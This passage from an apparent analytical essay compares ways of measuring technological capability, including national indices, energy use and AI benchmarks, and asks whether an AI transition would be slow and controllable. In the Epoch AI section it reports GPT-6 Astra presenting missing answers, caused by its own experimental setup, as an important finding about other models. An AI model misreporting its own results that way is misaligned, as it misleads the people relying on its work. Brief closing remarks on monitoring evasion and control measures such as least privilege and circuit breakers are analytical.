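3. Adjust each count using the other, repeatedly. A country scores higher if few others export its products, and a product scores higher if the countries that export it also export many other things.

In 2000 Malaysia and Pakistan each had 104 products on this list. An average of 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's. Malaysia therefore appeared to have rarer capabilities, although a simple count of products would have ranked the two countries equally.

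The measure does not use total output and has been used to predict later growth, so it meets the first condition fairly well. However, exports can misrepresent what a country can do. Archibugi and Coco point out that high-technology exports may simply reflect high-technology imports, as in Singapore and Hong Kong. In UNDP's data, high- and medium-technology goods made up 66.3 percent of Mexico's exports and 66.2 percent of those of the United States. Australia's share was only 16.2 percent, though it ranked ninth on the UN index.

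The usual version of the complexity index also sets the average country to zero every year. If every country's capabilities doubled while trade kept the same pattern, no score would change. The index can therefore show which countries are ahead, but not whether the world's technology is accelerating.

### Performance and energy

Engineers can measure progress at the frontier by tracking the performance of individual technologies. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared ways of forecasting the cost of 62 technologies. One of the best was Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Christopher Magee and colleagues tracked performance in 28 fields, using measures such as power per kilogram or bits per second. Annual improvement ranged from about 3 percent for electric motors, which is a doubling in more than 20 years, to about 65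 percent for optical telecommunications, which is a doubling in less than a year and a half.

These measures have natural units and do not depend on national output. But a society uses thousands of technologies, and combining them into one measure requires deciding how much weight to give each. If motors and optical links get equal weight, the average rate is far higher than if motors get most of the weight. Economists would normally weight technologies by spending on each, which makes the combined measure depend on economic output again.

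A curve for one device can also level off while technology as a whole keeps advancing. According to Oswalt, a device typically improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as it approaches its limits. The whole field can still grow exponentially because new devices take over, as trains did from mail coaches. Tracking passenger speed rather than coach performance would capture that change.

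Energy use offers a single unit for all technologies and periods. The anthropologist Leslie White argued in 1943 that culture advances as people harness more energy per person or use it more efficiently. The historian Ian Morris later estimated energy capture, which includes food and fuel, for the most developed societies in the West:

| Date | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 |
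| Around year 1 | 31,000 |
| 1700 | 32,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 |

The long-run increase is about 57-fold, which fits the premise that techne has grown while brains have hardly changed. But the figures for the Roman Empire and 1700 are almost the same, even though Europeans in 1700 had printing presses, telescopes, mechanical clocks and ships that could cross oceans. White's second factor, efficiency, explains how technology can improve without more energy, but it is much harder to measure across a whole society.

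The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev applied the same idea to possible alien civilisations in 1964. His Type I civilisation used about as much energy as humanity did then, Type II uses the output of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan turned this into a continuous scale, on which Type I requires about 2,500 times as much power as Kardashev's Type I did:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. At 20 trillion watts, roughly humanity's present use, K is 0.73. Doubling that power would raise K by only 0.03. The scale is clear and independent of money, but it is too coarse for forecasting the next few decades of AI research. Less efficient machines also raise the score, because they use more power.

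A country's energy use depends heavily on its circumstances. In UNDP's data, Norway used 24,607 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person and South Korea 4,497, yet South Korea ranked fifth on the Technology Achievement Index and Norway 12th. Norway has cheap hydroelectric power, cold winters and metal smelters, so its higher electricity use is not evidence that it has five times South Korea's technological capability.

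### Measuring one person or one machine

Jebari and Lundborg claim that techne varies more between individuals than intelligence does. A national average can't test this claim because it can hide large differences, even between regions. India ranked 63rd on the UN index, but UNDP expected that technology hubs in countries like India would count as leaders or potential leaders if they were scored separately. This suggests that access to technology varies widely, but not that it varies more than intelligence.

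Some of the measures could apply to an individual, with different results for people and machines:

| Measure | One engineer | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Possible, but depends on the price of her work | Possible, but depends on how to value its output and computing power |
| Tool counts | Count the tools she can use | Count the programs and equipment it can operate |
| Technology adoption | Record which technologies she uses and how often | Similar, but its developer may decide what it can use |
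| National indices | Some parts apply, such as schooling | Schooling and literacy have no clear equivalent |
| Economic complexity | Not applicable without a comparable record of trade | Not applicable for the same reason |
| Performance | Speed or accuracy at a particular job | The same |
| Energy use | The power of the machines she controls | The power it uses or controls, which may fall as it becomes more efficient |

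Tool counts are the easiest measure to transfer from a society to an individual person or AI system. A Tiwi adult could plausibly use many of the society's 11 food-getting tools, so individual and collective techne would have been fairly close. In an industrial country, nobody can operate more than a tiny fraction of the available equipment. If the count includes equipment that a person or an AI system can hire others to operate, it mostly measures how much money they have and what they are permitted to do.

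A more direct measure would use a fixed set of problems, like the 20 repair and construction jobs in the example of the engineer. An examiner would count how many jobs each person or machine finished with its usual tools. The result would not depend on national output, and it would be clear whose capability was being measured once the examiner had decided which tools and helpers to allow. The scale would still be a problem, because someone who finishes 12 jobs instead of four does not necessarily have three times as much techne, and adding ten welding jobs to the list would raise a welder's score without changing what the welder can do.

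## What do tests of AI systems measure?

AI researchers already test AI systems on fixed sets of problems, like the 20 jobs in the engineer's town. Some tests measure cognitive ability and give the system as little equipment as possible. Others measure whether it can finish work with tools, which is closer to techne. A few measures track how much AI speeds up technological progress, so far mostly progress in AI itself.

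### Tests of cognitive ability

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two chess programs start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain strength after 500 games while the other needs 50 million. By Chollet's definition, the one that needed fewer games is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition does not lower a system's score for knowledge that its developer built in.

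Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to match his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in 2026, gives the model's score on this version as 99.9 percent. According to MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, the test's organisers called this a real advance in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. Their caution fits Chollet's definition, since developers who know what kind of puzzle to expect can train on similar ones.

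*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test scores. Ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, each count for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

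Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, but the average hides this. A geometric mean, which Archibugi and Coco considered for their national index, would give both models an overall score of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against mistaking equipment for ability. Searching the web may help a model answer a question correctly, but it can also conceal an unreliable memory. Their approach resembles testing the engineer in an empty room, without her equipment.

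Aggregate indices such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* take a more statistical approach. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how to build a similar scale for mathematics, using a method from human testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If b is 150 and a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, a model at 160 has 73 percent, and a model at 170 has 88 percent. Every 10 points of ability multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so the scale is logarithmic, like chess ratings. It has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed the mathematics scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

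This method can compare models that were never given the same tests, as long as other models' results link the tests. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) recommends such "benchmark stitching" for extrapolating AI capabilities. But the method assumes that one number describes a model well enough. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software (164 to 167), while its mathematics score is 170. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had similarly found in 2025 that one general dimension explained much of the variation in benchmark scores, while a second distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

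Software benchmarks usually let a model run code and see the results, so a higher index score can reflect better use of tools as well as better unaided cognition.

### Tests of work done with tools

METR's time horizon expresses an AI system's success at work in terms of human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert.
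2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure refers to human working time, and the model may finish such a task much sooner. Ord's warning that the horizon measures reliability, not speed, applies here.

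The agents can write and run programs, and in HCAST, one of METR's main sets of tasks, the human experts worked under the same conditions. The horizon therefore compares people and machines with similar equipment, as a test of techne should. But most of the tasks involve software, so the horizon is weak evidence of the ability to run a laboratory or a factory.

METR also has trouble finding tasks that are long enough. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. At the doubling time of 131 days that Tadepalli uses, a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes would reach about 33 hours in a year. Measuring that horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than 33 hours. Preparing them takes a lot of skilled work, since timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant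 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Its 240 projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and product design. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. The agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

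The best agent in October 2025 succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects. About 46 percent of the failures involved poor quality, and about 36 percent involved missing or incomplete pieces. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The best model still failed most of the projects, but its score was more than 16 times the best score from 13 months earlier.

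Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders check each result against the standards Epoch AI expects its employees to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. It still counts every task as a failure, because an employee would have had to correct or redo the work.

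One of these failures was a mistake in judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. The models taking the test generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

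Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. The 17-point difference shows that the index does not capture something that matters for this work. But the test is small, and one organisation's tasks may suit one model.

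The same models rank in the opposite order on GDPx, a different test of professional work with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) place GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. So there is no single ranking of models by ability to work, just as there is none by cognitive ability.

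### Measures of research speed

A laboratory could also measure AI by its effect on technological progress. Tadepalli notes that there is no agreed measure of how far AI research has been automated, and that each company reports different statistics. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Only the first directly concerns AI's contribution to research, and it measures the share of work AI does rather than the results, which may lag behind if people still do the slowest steps.

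METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concentrates on results. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. They measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

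*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also relies heavily on tasks with clear answers. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how AI's contribution was separated from other causes.

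Even a company's public and private statements can differ. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller number.

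These figures describe the pace of AI progress, whereas a growth model needs to know how much AI adds to research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to convert one into the other:

1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
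2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's estimate for the present is about 10 times.

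This is close to the figure of about 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report, and well above the fourfold gain that engineers reported for an earlier model. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence. The second step assumes that labour can partly replace experiments, and if the two were strong complements, no amount of labour would be enough. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster when they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at estimating the time they save.

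Inferring AI's research ability from how fast AI improved would be circular, like inferring techne from economic output. A growth model needs a separate measurement of that ability, which a modeller could then compare with later progress.

One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. This is before the second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed common limits based partly on this measure. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Pretraining loss comes closer than the other measures to describing a model without equipment, because predicting text requires no tools.

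Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds that loss is an excellent research tool but omits the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives examples that use Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
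| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly equal losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. These differences are closer to the difference between a talent and a trained ability. They don't show that tools produced the gains, because reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

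Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit. According to oaoage, developers could shift the loss by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit might push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan wants companies to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the effect of AI on AI research.

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test data.

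### Mathematics and freelance work

The results for GPT-6 Astra show how far apart tests can be, even for a single model:

| Test | What the system has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI's own work | Meet the standards for an employee | 65% |
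| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | about 21% |

Mathematics benchmarks are near saturation, even though the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was only about 5 percent in July 2025. Tests based on paid freelance projects are much further from saturation. Someone who believes in techne might take this difference as evidence that cognitive ability and the ability to get things done are separate quantities.

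Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A mathematics problem has one answer to get right, whereas a freelance project has many parts, and a serious mistake in one of them can make a client reject the whole. Suppose each project has ten independent requirements and the agent has to meet all of them:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| 69% | 2.4% |
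| 85.5% | 21% |
| 91.5% | 41% |
| 99% | 90% |

On these assumptions, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index would correspond to an increase from about 69 to 91.5 percent in the share of individual requirements met. A model that completes one project in five may therefore be closer to success than its score suggests. Epoch AI's test gives credit for each standard met, which is one reason its scores are higher.

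The tests also sample different skills. An architect's drawing has to look right as well as be correct, and no program can check it as it can check a numerical answer. Developers can use automatic checks to train a model on millions of mathematics problems, but they have no equally easy way to train it to satisfy a client. Epoch AI similarly warns that its evidence that AI progress has accelerated comes mostly from programming and mathematics.

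The most common failures in freelance work don't point to a lack of equipment. Better video-editing software would not help an agent that can't tell when an animation looks wrong. GPT-6 Astra's mistake in Epoch AI's pilot experiment was also in interpreting results, and a faster computer would have produced the same missing answers. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same tools in Epoch AI's test, the 17-point gap between them must come from abilities that the index measures badly.

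The contrast between AI's performance in mathematics and in freelance work is therefore good evidence against using one benchmark score for all of AI's abilities. It is weak evidence that techne is a separate quantity, because broader tests of cognitive ability could account for much of the contrast. Evidence for techne has to come from cases where the model stays the same and its equipment changes.

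### The effect of tools on scores

John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues provided such a case in *SWE-agent* (2024). They used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real faults in open-source programs. In one arrangement, a search program picked out relevant files and the model wrote a correction in a single attempt. In the other, software called SWE-agent let the model open files, edit them and run tests through commands designed for language models. They tried both arrangements with two models:

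| Model | Files from a search program | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.8% | 10.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo solved almost ten times as many problems with SWE-agent as with the search program, although its parameters were the same. Claude 3 Opus outscored GPT-4 Turbo with the search program, but GPT-4 Turbo scored higher with SWE-agent. Averaged over the two models, using SWE-agent instead of the search program added about 9 percentage points. Averaged over the two programs, the models differed by only about a quarter of a point. The comparison shows that a score measures a model together with the software around it. It does not show that software generally matters more than the model, because both models came from the same generation.

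Published comparisons often mix improvements in the model with improvements in its equipment. MindStudio points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, which the older models in OpenAI's chart lacked. The increase in the score therefore reflects both changes. It is also unclear whether the adapter counts as equipment. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly at the same games, and most people would call that a problem with memory rather than tools.

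Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and found acceleration in three: its own index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Models trained to reason at length improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Scores on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, fitted a straight line. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Part of the recent acceleration may therefore depend on tools, but Epoch AI also suggests that developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change of pace.

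Giving every model the same software only partly solves the problem. OpenAI did this in one comparison of how often models cause unintended harm while using a computer, running them in a generic agent program without the extra safeguards in its own products. The same program may still suit one model better than another, as SWE-agent did. A test with only one program also can't measure how much each model gains from the software around it.

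A test that separates model from equipment would have to vary both:

1. Choose tasks that a system can attempt with or without tools, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Choose several models and several sets of equipment. One set should contain no tools, another a web browser and the means to run code, and a third specialised software for the job.
3. Run every model with every set, several times, with the same limits on time and cost.
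4. Compare models that have the same equipment, then compare sets of equipment used by the same model.

If the best model stays ahead by the same margin with every set of equipment, the effects of model and equipment are additive. If its lead grows as the equipment improves, the two are partly complements, as intelligence and tools were for the engineer in her workshop. Human experts could take the same test with the same sets of equipment, which would also test Jebari and Lundborg's claim that people differ more with tools than without them.

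To study progress over time, researchers could run an old AI model with new equipment and a new AI model with old equipment. Suppose the old model finishes 10 tasks with old equipment and 25 with new, and the new model finishes 30 with old equipment and 60 with new. Upgrading both adds 50 tasks, of which the new equipment accounts for 15 if researchers upgrade it first, but 30 if they upgrade the model first. A growth model would need all four results, because neither 15 nor 30 alone describes the equipment's contribution.

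The separation becomes harder as developers increasingly train models to use particular tools, because some of a model's skill with a browser is then in its parameters and remains when the browser is taken away. Researchers could address this by inventing a tool that no model has seen and measuring how quickly each model learns to use it. Such a test would apply Chollet's definition of intelligence to the ability to turn equipment into techne.

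## Would a transition driven by techne be slow and controllable?

Jebari and Lundborg expect machines to overtake people slowly, because techne varies so much between individuals, and they expect human organisations to be able to control AI. Nobody has a measure of individual techne that could test these forecasts directly, but simple arithmetic and recent events provide some evidence about both.

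### The width of the human range

The earlier illustration had a machine gaining a fixed number of points each year, so it took ten times as long to cross a range ten times as wide. Growth by a fixed percentage gives a very different result. If the machine's ability doubles at regular intervals, then

crossing time = doubling time × log₂(w)

Here w is the ability of the most capable person divided by that of the least capable. Doubling w adds only one doubling time. The table uses invented ranges, 1.5-fold for intelligence and 1,000-fold or more for techne. It also assumes that ratios of ability are meaningful, which IQ scores can't establish.

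| Growth of machine ability | 1.5-fold range | 1,000-fold range | Million-fold range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 7 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| Doubles every month | 18 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| First doubling takes a year, each later one a quarter less time | 7 months | 3 years 9 months | Just under 4 years |

As Jebari and Lundborg argue, a wider range prolongs the transition if the pace is steady. If ability doubles at regular intervals, the 1,000-fold range takes 17 times as long to cross as the 1.5-fold one. But the length of the transition also depends on how fast ability grows, which the width of the range does not determine. A machine whose ability doubled every month would cross the 1,000-fold range in 10 months, only three months longer than a machine whose ability doubled every year would take to cross the 1.5-fold range.

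In the last row, which describes explosive growth, making the range another 1,000 times as wide adds less than three months. The argument from variance is therefore nearly circular. Large differences between people make the transition long only if machine ability is not already growing explosively, and the absence of explosive growth is what the argument is supposed to show.

Machines may also start to speed up their own progress before they reach the top of the human range. Suppose AI researchers have 50 times the techne of the least capable person, and the most capable person has 1,000 times as much. A machine that starts level with the least capable person and doubles its techne every year would match the researchers after 5.6 years and would need another 4.3 years at that pace to reach the top. If it takes over AI research once it matches the researchers, and the next doubling takes six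 months and each later one half as long as the one before, it would reach the top in less than a year. The wide range would still provide a long warning, because the machine would first spend more than five years overtaking people with less techne than the researchers.

### Handing tools to machines

The arithmetic assumes that machines have to pass gradually through the human range. Whether they do depends on why the range is so wide. People differ in techne partly because training is slow, and a second welder needs as many years to learn the trade as the first. They also differ because tools, money and authority are unevenly distributed. For example, a junior employee promoted to managing director of a foundry gains control of it overnight without learning anything.

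Machines, like people, can gain techne by being appointed to a role. A company can give an AI agent its source code, its documentation and a cloud computing account in one afternoon. It can also copy a trained system, including everything the system has learned, but it can't copy a human welder's skills this way. Humans may therefore differ widely in techne partly for reasons that would not slow machines down.

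Abilities that machines already have also become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed amount of AI work by at least a factor of four each year. If the cost kept falling fourfold a year, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect much cognitive work to become a commodity, available from many suppliers, even if the best models stop improving. As an example of what AI can already do, they cite an AI-assisted translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks.

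This forecast has limits. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced models may need far more computing power, and that companies may use the extra chips for research instead of serving customers. They also leave out robotics and legal restrictions, although they expect both to matter greatly.

Some parts of techne are much harder to hand over. Experienced technicians have tacit skills that they can't fully put into words, such as hearing that a pump is about to fail. A machine would need recordings or practice to learn these skills. The delay might occur only once, since other machines with the same sensors could copy what the first one learned. Laboratories and factories can't be copied this way. Even if a developer copies the software that runs a chip factory, someone has to build each new factory.

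*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore predicts that progress would accelerate unevenly across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, because reasoning and simulation can advance them. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

Laws can also cause delays. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule that requires at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. An AI system could analyse the trial data in minutes, but it would not shorten the notice period.

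A transition driven by techne would probably be fast where the tools are software and slow where they are buildings, machines or permits, so no single crossing time would describe it.

### Factoring a number and connecting a network

Two results from 2026 illustrate the difference between giving a machine equipment and relying on its reasoning. The first concerns RSA encryption, which depends on the difficulty of recovering two prime numbers from their product. RSA-896 is one such product, a 270-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors, which Weis found on 19 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

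*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The project took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. If all the computing took place within those ten days, an average of about 1,100 GPUs were running at once.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition raised it to 862 bits on 3 September with the AI agent Devin, and Weis raised it to 896 bits 16 days later.

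The agents made progress quickly because most of the necessary techne already existed. Mathematicians had worked out the method, programmers had written the software, and data centres had spare chips. This supports the view that machines can acquire techne fast. But someone had to let the agents use those chips, and on a single GPU the same calculation would have taken about 30 years. The method also has limits even with this much hardware, and Ivezic considers the much larger RSA-2048 out of reach of ordinary computers.

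The second result concerns minimum spanning trees. Suppose an electricity company wants to connect a group of towns and knows what a line between each pair would cost. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of lines that connects them all. Otakar Borůvka published a method for finding one in 1926. Any method has to examine every possible line, so its running time must be at least proportional to the number of possible lines.

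By 1995 researchers had reached this speed on average with a method that makes random choices. The best method without random choices, which Bernard Chazelle published in 2000, came extremely close. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed the gap in November 2026. In a blog post that month, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that the three credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the work. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), another paper from that November, already lists a deterministic linear-time algorithm among its references.

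This discovery required only computers to run the model and people who could check its reasoning, with no laboratory or factory. It is a good example for the view that cognitive ability drives progress, but it adds little to what people can do in practice. Chazelle's method was at most about 4 times slower than the ideal for any network that would fit in a computer, and simpler methods often run faster on real networks. Factoring RSA-896 took far more equipment and gave the equipment's owners the new ability to break encryption keys of that size.

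Two cases can't establish a general rule. An equally abstract discovery about a different problem could save a lot of computing or make a factory more efficient. Both results were also easier to check than most practical work. Anyone can multiply two primes, and specialists can go through a proof, but an engineer may have to wait years to learn whether a new alloy resists corrosion.

### Vinding's forecasts

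Vinding did not expect machines to reach this level so soon. In 2022 he thought they would take many decades, or even centuries, to surpass the human abilities that matter most for growth. In 2023 he added three reasons to expect AI progress to slow down within a few years:

- If past trends continued, the computing for the largest AI model would cost more than the entire annual output of the United States by about 2026.
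- Memory chips were improving much more slowly than AI models were growing.
- Developers would soon run out of high-quality text to train on, probably before 2026.

Instead, progress sped up on most of Epoch AI's measures of capability. Genewein and colleagues include a proof about the equations of fluid flow in their list of AI results, and Eisele describes a proof by a research version of Claude that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. The obstacles were real, but developers got around them, for instance by improving efficiency and using reinforcement learning, which depends less on existing text.

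Vinding's forecast of decades could still be right for physical abilities. A model that can prove theorems can't necessarily repair a pump, and the best AI agents still fail at most freelance projects. But that timescale already looks much too long for the cognitive abilities that research depends on.

His economic forecasts have been more accurate. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that American or world output would more than double by 2027, and less than a 20 percent chance that self-improving AI would ever make the economy double in under a year. At the 2.6 percent growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for 2025, American business output would take 27 years to double.

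Vinding based these forecasts partly on the long slowdown in world economic growth, which averaged more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s but about 3 percent in the 2010s, although computers had become far better than people at calculation and storing information. He asked why computers surpassing people at planning or programming should have a larger effect than surpassing them at arithmetic did.

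In Tadepalli's task model, the tasks that AI can't do limit research output, and the limit rises steeply as fewer of them remain. Automating the last tasks may therefore raise output much more than automating the first, so slow growth today doesn't rule out fast growth later.

So Vinding was wrong about the pace of AI but has so far been right about the economy. Together, these results weakly support his central claim that cognitive ability is only one of several bottlenecks to growth. If it were the only important one, such rapid progress in AI should have had a larger effect on output. The support is weak because the output figures are for 2025, before the strongest models appeared, and because companies need time to reorganise their work around a new technology.

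### Ability and power

Even a fast transition might leave people in control if organisations were strong enough. A large firm or a state has far more techne than any individual. A machine could therefore have more techne than the most capable person and still be much weaker than the organisation that runs it. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as more intelligent and capable than large organisations, so this machine would not be a superintelligence in their sense.

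This advantage provides extra time, but the amount again depends on the speed of growth. If an organisation has 1,000 times the techne of the most capable person, the crossing takes ten years longer for a machine whose techne doubles every year, but only ten months longer for one whose techne doubles every month.

Organisations have another advantage, which does not depend on speed. They supply the chips, accounts and laboratories that give machines much of their techne, and they can withdraw access as quickly as they grant it. The owner of the GPUs that factored RSA-896 could have stopped the project at any time by switching them off.

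Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* by separating an AI system's abilities from its power. A system that can design a power station has an ability, but it can't build one unless somebody gives it money, land and contractors. They regard "superintelligence" as an incoherent concept because it runs the two together. They also think organisations can control AI without having to give it the right goals or have a person approve every action. Their methods include:

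- least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs for its job
- circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it behaves outside set limits
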